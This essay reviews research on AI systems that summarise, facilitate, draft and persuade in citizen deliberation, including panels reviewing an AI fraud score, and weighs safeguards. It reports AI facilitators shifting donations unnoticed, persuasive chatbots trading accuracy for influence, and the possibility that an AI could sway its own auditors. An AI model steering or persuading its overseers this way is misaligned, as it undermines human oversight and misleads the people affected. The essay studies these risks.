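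Using a different AI model as the grader may change the results unpredictably. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge how well different drafting methods represented a group's views. One method's statements beat the standard version in 26% of the comparisons that a GPT model decided and 87% of those that a Claude model decided. The models were small and the test covered only ten discussions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the results depend partly on the choice of grader.

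### Writing the briefing

Deliberators who can't read thousands of public comments need a summary. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. When comments come in several languages, the summary often adopts the framing of the majority's language. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a category such as "community impact" or leave them out.

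The example is hypothetical, and some of the problem would arise in any summary. The 200 comments are 2% of the total, so a proportional summary of 2,500 words would give them 50 words. A human summariser would face the same limit, but she might notice that the 200 people were describing something nobody else had seen and give them half a page.

Rare comments may matter most to a panel reviewing an AI system. If a few dozen young people report that the benefits office kept investigating them after they left care, this could be the panel's first sign of a serious fault. A summary that put their reports under "delays and communication" would contain nothing false, and the panel would have no particular reason to ask for the originals.

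### Running the discussion

The best evidence on AI facilitators comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). In the larger of its studies, 675 people in groups of three helped to divide real money among charities. In each of three rounds, members divided a budget privately, discussed it in a chat room for five minutes and divided it again. One round had no facilitator, one had an AI that summarised the discussion, and one had an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the final donations.

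Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed fairly closely without help. But both changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had instructed either AI to disfavour it. The researchers think, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators often repeated and formalised unusual proposals, which gave those proposals more weight. This helps explain why allocations changed most for the charities people disagreed about, though it is less clear why the Global Fund for Women received less under both facilitators.

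The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they designed the study to measure agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 chances of a fluke, but the shifts for this charity were probably too large to be luck. The setting is also very different from a panel that meets for several days.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts show that turns were about as unevenly divided as before and that people took slightly fewer of them. The summarising AI wrote 186 words per discussion, more than the three humans combined. Parisi and colleagues also found that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. An agency that judged its facilitator by a satisfaction survey would therefore not detect that influence.

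Written rules of neutrality might not prevent this. For example, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI that helps people reflect on a policy and must not argue for or against it, praise or criticise a person's position, or try to make that position less extreme. A facilitator could obey these rules and still repeat one member's figure until everyone treated it as the starting point.

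### Drafting the group's conclusion

Google DeepMind also built the best-known system for drafting a group's conclusion, the Habermas Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

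1. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write an opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to choose which to show.
4. The members rank the statements, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members rank the new versions.

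In one experiment, members of 75 groups compared statements written by the machine with statements written by human mediators. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus if their statements won. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other groups, members' positions moved closer together after they used the machine, by about eight points on a 100-point measure of agreement. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge.

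The machine represented minority opinions well, better than many human committees would. The researchers measured where each text fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones.

It is less clear why people's opinions changed. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues argue that bias in the machine didn't cause these shifts, because groups that saw more statements on one side of a question didn't move significantly further towards that side. But this test compares groups with one another, so it would miss a slant that all the statements shared. It also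 measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, so it can't detect whether a balanced statement leaves out a consideration that would have changed people's minds.

This should worry a reviewing body because the machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse, and it doesn't check facts. For example, the panel member from a refugee family knows that some of the birth years in the fraud records are estimates. She may be the only person who has noticed, and her colleagues may rank a statement about "improving data quality" above a statement that the score is unreliable for refugees. Giving minority positions extra weight might help her, but she is reporting a fact more than taking a position.

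Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the idea of democracy built into the machine. He makes three main complaints:

- **The agenda.** An AI generated the questions from examples that the designers had written, and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. The participants had no say.
- **The isolation.** Members write and vote in private and never answer one another. The machine does the work of combining their views, which he thinks reduces people to producing opinions and rating statements.
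- **The goal.** The machine has to end with a statement of agreement, although some conflicts have no resolution. He adds that Habermas himself described consensus as unattainable and wanted decisions to stay open to challenge.

The complaint about the agenda applies mainly to the experiments. Palomo Hernández concedes that people could use the machine on their own questions. The complaint about agreement is only partly justified. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

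Members' isolation from one another is the more serious problem for a reviewing body. Their criticisms reach other members only after the machine has reworded them, and if the machine misstates an objection, nobody else in the group has heard the original. This is closer to a very responsive consultation than to deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

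### Arguing with members one at a time

An AI can also change members' minds by talking to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

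More persuasive models were often less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to concentrate on facts. A panel member might reasonably take many specific figures as a sign that the assistant knew the subject.

An owner could do this with a small, freely available model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a far larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, so an owner wouldn't need personal data on the panel.

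Effects on votes seem to be smaller. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, discuss experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. The effect was at least 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A panel's question about a fraud threshold is more like the ballot measure, because few people have a long-standing attachment to a particular threshold.

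Participants in these studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes of Lin's experiments. Knowing this may make people more careful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. Panel members might be similarly wary if someone tells them that the contractor runs their assistant.

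A panel also hears from people, so it matters whether a human advocate could be as persuasive as an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours each. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

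The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that AI would have less of an advantage in a spoken hearing where each side gets ten minutes than in a chat window that members consult at home.

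### Speaking for members who aren't there

Some developers want AI to deliberate in people's place. Low and colleagues' platform, HABERMOLT, gives each user an AI agent that interviews her and keeps notes on her views. The agent then joins discussions for her, at intervals she sets. It writes her opinion from its notes, ranks possible group statements and sometimes proposes one. She can correct any of this later, or have the agent interview her about a particular topic beforehand.

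The researchers compared opinions within each discussion using cosine similarity, a measure that approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

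Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. This is some evidence that different systems share biases. The comparison has weaknesses, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. But if agents fill gaps in their notes with what a language model would say anyway, a panel of 54 agents could amount to only a few independent opinions.

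Users could correct their agents, and a weekly email invited them to check something their agent had done. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a decision while participation appears wide, and that the people they misrepresent may never notice.

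For a panel reviewing an AI system, this would come close to having AI on both sides of the review. A claimant's agent might have notes that she values privacy and supports tackling fraud, but it would have no record that an investigator had turned up at her flat on the morning of her mother's funeral unless it had asked.

### Shaping opinions before anyone meets

People may also come to a deliberation with opinions that AI helped to form. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when it suggested how to continue a sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely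 as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,582 people in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. People moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept its suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than reading ready-made arguments, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

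This looks inconsistent with the finding that people resist a chatbot they consider biased. The difference may be that people arguing with a chatbot know which arguments come from it, whereas writers quickly make a suggested half-sentence part of their own text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people use such assistants, found that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered, so they could feel independent even as it limited which ideas they considered.

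Working with a biased system may have a similar effect on officials. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. A caseworker who has seen high fraud scores for young claimants for three years might sincerely tell a panel that, in her experience, young claimants need closer scrutiny. The panel would take this as independent confirmation of the score.

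### Human chairs steer too

These problems would be a weak argument against AI if people steered deliberations just as badly, and people have interfered without any help from software. The organisers of the Brussels jury told facilitators to discourage questions about whether to use AI at all, and Robodebt's officials withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own opinion. Groups converged in much the same way when a human's statement won, so some of the convergence probably comes from mediation itself. Ohren and colleagues cite work suggesting that AI facilitation can give women a more equal voice than traditional in-person discussions. They also report the worry that AI may favour standard language over storytelling, which claimants often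 use to explain what happened to them.

AI can also help people talk without changing their views on policy. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their positions on policy didn't change.

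AI facilitation may well steer a panel less than a bad human chair would, and perhaps less than an average one. Parisi's study can't settle this because it had no human facilitators for comparison. But across a hundred panels, human chairs will have different slants that partly cancel out, whereas one popular model could tilt every panel the same way. The formula for correlated errors applies to panels as well as to their members.

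An AI's conflicts of interest are also easier to overlook than a person's. Few people would let the official who set the fraud threshold chair the panel reviewing it, however fair-minded she was. The same objection applies to the contractor's chatbot, but an agency may see it as office equipment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by several of the Habermas Machine's developers, notes that people saw the machine's statements as more impartial than human ones, and warns that one-to-one coaching by AI carries added risks of manipulation. An owner who wanted to steer the deliberation would benefit from a reputation for impartiality even more than a mediator that deserved it.

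### How far this carries over to reviewing AI

Most of these experiments concerned charities, elections or general political questions. The closest evidence on reviewing an AI's decisions comes from Chiang's study, in which groups relied on a risk score more than individuals did. But the algorithm that produced the score didn't write the groups' briefing, run their discussion or draft their conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own could persuade the people auditing it, but they did not observe this.

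The effects could be smaller on a real panel. Its members can hear from the other side, ask for documents and take a week to think. They also know they are there to find fault with an AI, which may make them suspicious of anything a chatbot tells them.

There are also reasons to expect larger effects. In the debating experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Most panel members will know very little about how a fraud score works, and they can't easily check a claim about the software without asking an expert or another piece of software.

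AI can therefore probably influence a panel reviewing AI, but we can only guess how much. A fairly simple experiment would give a better estimate. Researchers could give several dozen panels the same fraud score, built on the same skewed records. The system that produced the score would brief some panels, an unrelated AI would brief others, and a human official would brief the rest. The researchers would then count how many panels in each group asked whom the office had investigated.

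## Ways to keep the deliberation independent

A panel can use AI and still check AI, as long as some of its information doesn't come through AI. People have proposed several ways to provide such information, but each keeps only part of a review independent. Researchers have tested some of these methods lightly and others not at all.

### Evidence from someone other than the operator

An agency that runs a fraud score usually supplies the error rates and picks the cases for review. Giving this work to a separate body would stop the agency from controlling what the panel sees. Sometimes that body would need only one more figure, such as how many people the agency had investigated in each age group. But if the agency investigated people on suspicion rather than at random, its records can't show how common fraud is, and someone would have to collect new evidence.

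An auditor could investigate 1,000 younger and 1,000 older claimants chosen at random. If 2% of each group commit fraud, she would find about 20 cases in each, enough to rule out a fivefold difference in fraud rates. She would also investigate about 1,960 honest people, and the panel would have to decide whether the finding justified that.

The evidence for this safeguard comes from cases, not experiments. In Amsterdam, outside reporters found a bias in Smart Check that the city hadn't tested for. In Australia, the Ombudsman relied on the departments responsible for Robodebt for its facts and cleared the scheme. Even the reporters needed the city's data, so a separate body with no legal right to the records may find little.

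### Human facilitators and human-written briefings

If one person writes the briefing and another chairs the discussion, no AI decides which comments the panel reads or whose point gets repeated. Citizens' panels worked this way long before language models existed, so it is feasible, but paying for it is difficult.

*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes an attempt by Demos, a British think tank, to run deliberation with fewer facilitators. In Camden, London, 41 residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions. Trained facilitators ran part of the discussion, and for the rest, small groups mostly ran themselves while software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Depending on the session, 83% to 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views in the groups without a facilitator. But some of these groups sat in silence at first, and one resident noticed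 two people who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Demos gives no matching figure for the facilitated discussions, so it is hard to say how much the residents lost by not having a facilitator.

The software in Camden only detected silence, so it could do little to slant an argument. Google DeepMind's AI facilitators, by contrast, summarised proposals and seem to have given some of them extra weight. A panel that can't afford a facilitator at every table could therefore automate the timekeeping and leave the summaries to people.

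Human facilitators have slants of their own, as the Brussels jury showed. This safeguard can also fail because an official with only a few days to summarise 10,000 comments may well paste them into a chatbot and put her own name on the result. The panel should ask how she wrote the briefing and read some of the comments itself. If 2% of the comments raise a particular problem, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would take about five hours at two minutes per comment, although a tired reader might still miss the relevant one.

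### Democracy-in-the-loop

Another approach keeps AI in the deliberation but makes it harder to use without thinking. Ohren and colleagues call theirs "democracy-in-the-loop". They object that an ordinary human-in-the-loop system relies on one person to represent everyone's interests, and that this person can rarely challenge the system's purpose. They would replace that person with a deliberating group that can dispute the AI's sources and assumptions and have them changed as the work goes on.

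Their main tool is "meaningful frictions", obstacles that designers add to make people stop and think. They tried these in four workshops in late 2024, using a chatbot built on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Participants discussed how the European Union could support a fair transition for workers as AI changes the labour market.

| Workshop | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
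| Brussels | About 30, half of them from policymaking bodies | 2.5 hours |
| Kraków | 16 economics students | 5 hours |
| Madrid | 12 people recruited through a local organisation | 5 hours |
| Dublin | 12 people from technology and design | 2.5 hours |

The chatbot had four main frictions:

- The group had to agree on a question before the facilitator typed it in.
- A 30-question quiz assigned each participant one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic", which influenced how the AI framed its answers. Many online services do this secretly, but here participants could see it and object.
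- Participants could see the chatbot's 30 sources and choose among them.
- The chatbot answered in flat, official-sounding policy papers, which the designers hoped people would criticise.

People questioned what the papers left out and complained that the eight labels oversimplified their views. The Kraków students distrusted government sources, and some people in Madrid were uneasy about the news media. Because they had to agree on a question, several groups discussed the underlying problem before proposing solutions.

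It is hard to know whether the frictions caused any of this, because no group used the chatbot without them. The evidence consists of field notes and hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards. The facilitators had also invited criticism, and people who attend a workshop on AI and democracy may already have many criticisms. A better test would randomly assign groups to a chatbot with or without frictions, leave the same important point out of its answers, and count how many groups noticed.

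Frictions are meant to stop people from uncritically accepting what an AI writes, but they don't correct bad evidence. A group can spend an hour perfecting a question to a chatbot that has only the benefits office's skewed records. Ohren and colleagues also warn that whoever designs the frictions has power over the discussion. For example, a rule that everyone must agree on each question would let one member block an awkward one. They think human facilitators remain essential, partly because the frictions made some discussions slower and more complicated. The method is therefore unlikely to save a city much money.

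### Asking several AIs

A panel could put the same question to AIs from different companies, so that no single model or owner controls the answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from more than one AI. In their main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

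With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task. It did not change significantly for predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

The main danger came from agreement. The researchers looked at cases where a person's first answer was right and most of the three advisers were wrong, and measured how often people kept their answer:

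| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Deferring to three advisers was reasonable because they were usually right when they agreed. But how reliable their agreement is depends on whether their errors are independent. If three advisers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 7% of the time.

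Now suppose that a fault in the records misleads all three in 20% of cases. In the other cases they err independently, often enough to keep each one's overall error rate at 30%. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 27% of the time, so it is hardly more reliable than an answer from one of them. The panel can't tell from the answers whether the errors are shared or independent.

The experiment's advisers were simple models built from the same data, and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations, so the results don't show how independent of each other AIs from different companies would be. Commercial models probably differ more, but they would all use the same office's records.

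Giving one AI the job of disagreeing might help. In the groups of five advisers, a single dissenter reduced how often people switched to the majority's answer, from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. But people also resist good advice more when someone dissents, and a three-to-two split left them no more accurate than before they saw any advice.

### Making the AI argue its case

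An AI can give people reasons to dispute instead of a verdict to accept or reject. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system of this kind and tested it on predictions about who would get into graduate school:

1. The person estimates an applicant's chances and says how much each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, helps or hurts.
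2. The AI gives its own estimate for each part.
3. The program highlights the parts on which they differ widely.
4. They discuss these differences, and either can revise an estimate.
5. The person makes the final prediction.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary AI that gave a recommendation and an explanation. They chose hard cases, in which the AI was right only half the time.

| | AI that argued | AI that gave a verdict |
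|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 47% | 65% |
| Right advice rejected | 32% | 29% |
| Correct predictions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Median time per case | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

Arguing with the AI reduced overreliance without making people reject much more good advice. Of the 48 people who argued with it, 15 noticed signs of bias, such as its counting Asian origin against an applicant. But the people who argued weren't significantly more accurate than people who worked without AI, and they took about ten times as long.

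At these rates, the formula for human correction implies that people improve on the AI's decisions only if the AI is wrong more than about 38% of the time. People might respond differently to a better AI, but we can't know how from this study. The study also tested individuals rather than panels.

This safeguard is meant to prevent passive acceptance, but it also gives an AI more opportunity to persuade. The AI in the study wasn't trying to win, but a contractor could supply one that was. Since AI's advantage over champion debaters came largely from its speed and the length of its responses, a panel could hold the AI to the same limits it would set for a human witness.

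### Public control of the tools

None of this helps much if the contractor owns the panel's software and can change it overnight. Weinberg, whose recommendations the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in May 2026, wants the public to control more of it:

- Governments and foundations would pay for open-source platforms whose code anyone can inspect.
- International bodies such as the OECD would help set standards for certifying the tools, much as standards already exist for election technology.
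- Public agencies would hire people who can audit the tools, and would renew contracts only after a real audit.
- The law would keep people's contributions within their own jurisdiction and prevent companies from reusing them without democratic approval.
- Participants would see how an AI had categorised their comments, and could correct its summary before it reached anyone with power.

There is little evidence yet of how well these proposals work. Weinberg cites Polis, an open-source program that lets participants watch opinion groups form, as a partial model. He admits that public programmes still largely fall short on transparency.

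His most testable proposal is to require AI summaries to preserve rare and dissenting views about as well as human summaries do. A tool that failed would be barred from public deliberations. A tester could add 20 comments about a rare problem to a copy of an old consultation, give it to both the AI and a human summariser, and check whether each summary mentioned the problem.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence, because the public owner may be the body under review. If AKSHI, the Albanian agency that runs Diella, also ran an appeal panel's assistant, the assistant would be publicly owned but not independent. Parliament, the courts or an ombudsman would be a better owner. Checks by participants could also be weak, since few HABERMOLT users ever corrected their agents.

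### Giving citizens their own AI

If an office uses AI to judge a claimant, she could use her own AI to question the office. Danaher considered this idea years before such assistants became common. He saw its appeal, because people would no longer have to wait for an expert to explain the systems that governed them, but he raised three objections. These objections look rather different now that capable models are cheap and widely used.

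AI-Voyager, a public system from the University of North Carolina, is a good test of these ways to keep deliberation independent. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 3,653 versions of laws, bills and other policy documents on AI. Users can ask questions about a document, open the passage behind each answer, and draft changes. They can also read the document through a "lens", such as that of a policymaker or an ordinary civilian.

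Danaher's first objection is that the benefits of data analysis go to whoever holds the data, usually a government or a large company. Cheap AI models have only partly weakened this objection. A claimant can now get help with a 300-page law in minutes, which used to require a lawyer. But AI-Voyager contains laws, not the benefits office's files, so it might help her find out whether the office may use her year of birth, but she can't learn from it how many honest people under 30 the office has flagged.

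He also objected that most people couldn't build an AI partner, so they would depend on the experts who could. People no longer need to build one, and they can compare several, including models that they or a charity can run, but they still depend on others. AI-Voyager, for example, uses commercial models, and the provider's content filter blocked four of the 360 questions in a test about public laws. Although that is a small number, neither the researchers nor the public chose which questions to block.

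The third objection concerns deference. At the time, teams of people and computers played the best chess, and Danaher noted that strong players could be worse partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. If people had to defer to their personal AIs to succeed, the AIs might hasten the loss of control they were supposed to prevent. Chess programs have since become much stronger, so a human partner presumably has even less to add.

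This objection has held up best. In a study of AI-Voyager, 24 people aged 18 to 24 explored a New York law on automated hiring and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. Citations made some of them trust the answers more, but they rarely opened the sources. One participant praised citations as a way to cross-check but said, "I have not checked the sources here."

The same study also gives some reason for hope. Participants knew almost nothing about either measure beforehand, yet they asked sensible questions about whom the rules covered and who would enforce them. One asked what would happen to people's data after a 60-day retention period, a gap that a legislator ought to fix. The AI had suggested a question about that period, which was useful, but the participant might not have thought of the subject otherwise. The study had no comparison group without AI, and most participants already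 used AI heavily.

A panel also differs from a chess team because it has to decide what to aim for, while the aim of chess is fixed. A panel member can let an AI calculate how many frauds a threshold would miss and still decide for herself how many innocent families the office may investigate. The danger is that she will defer to the AI on the second question because it was so good at the first.

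Some philosophers think a person's mind can extend into her tools, so if a notebook can be part of her memory, perhaps an AI can be part of her understanding. Danaher replies that this theory is controversial, and that using a calculator doesn't give anyone a conscious grasp of the steps. In practice, someone challenging a decision probably understood her own objection if she can respond to an official's answer without going back to the AI.

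### Who checks the last AI

Several of these safeguards add an AI to check an AI, which leaves open what checks the new one. In AI-Voyager, the same model writes the answers and checks each claim against the passages it cites. Without the check, the share of relevant passages found fell from 83.0% to 76.5%, because a failed check can trigger another search. But a model that misreads "explicit consent" when it writes an answer may misread it the same way when it checks. Gaikwad and colleagues say that the checks don't establish legal correctness. Another model wrote the 360 test questions, and a model also reviewed them.

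One reply is that the chain should end with a person. Whether this ends the regress in practice depends on what she can see and whether she has time to look. It works well when she can compare the answer with something definite, as the law students did when they clicked through to the date of a payment. It works less well if she doesn't look, like many of AI-Voyager's users, or if she has absorbed the system's errors, like a caseworker who has spent three years looking at its scores.

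Another reply is that if the checkers are diverse enough, one should catch what another misses. Suppose a fraud system has 100 faults. Twenty come from the office's skewed records, and no AI that relies on those records can find them. Each checker independently catches 70% of the other 80. One checker leaves 44 faults, two leave about 27 and three leave about 22, but adding more can't reduce the total below 20. A resident who asks whom the office investigated might find several of those 20 in an afternoon. Adding checkers with different evidence therefore helps much more than adding checkers from different companies that use the same evidence.

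The remaining option is to accept partial independence. Human institutions have the same limitation, since auditors check accounts and regulators check auditors, but the chain of checks has to end somewhere. This option seems the most realistic, provided that the agency says which faults its review could miss and tests the review as a whole. Someone outside the agency could plant a known fault in a copy of the system and see whether the panel finds it. If it does, that would be good evidence that the review can catch that kind of fault, but the test can't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

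### What a review without AI would cost

The simplest way to avoid the regress is to leave AI out of the review. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues note in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) that citizens' assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often have only 100 to 200 members. Their AI interviewer conducted more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days, which would take one person three weeks at six interviews a day.

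A smaller review would cost less, roughly $50,000 in total. If 12 residents spend five seven-hour days on the benefits office's fraud score at $30 an hour, their pay comes to $12,600. If 10,000 people have sent comments, reading them at two minutes each takes 333 hours, or about $13,300 at $40 an hour. Facilitators, an independent statistician and a room would add another $25,000.

Spending $50,000 would be absurd for one disputed benefit, but for a rule that affects all 50,000 of the office's claimants, it comes to a dollar each. Amsterdam spent ten times that total developing Smart Check.

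Time may be the bigger obstacle. A single reader would need more than eight weeks to read the comments, so a 30-day hold on the system would expire when she was about halfway through. Four readers could finish in about two weeks. With 100,000 comments, even four readers would need about five months, and the reading alone would cost $133,000.

AI can process a large number of interviews without losing what people originally said. Fulay and colleagues had an AI predict where each interviewee stood on a policy, but let other participants hear recordings of that person's own words. People who explored these interviews found the decisions more legitimate, even when they disagreed with them. That finding doesn't show that the predictions were right, but anyone who doubted a prediction could listen to the interviewee's recordings.

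A city with 40 automated systems would spend a total of about $2 million to review each one once a year without AI. Most cities would probably let AI do much of the reading and have people read a random sample of the comments and those about the systems that can do the most harm.
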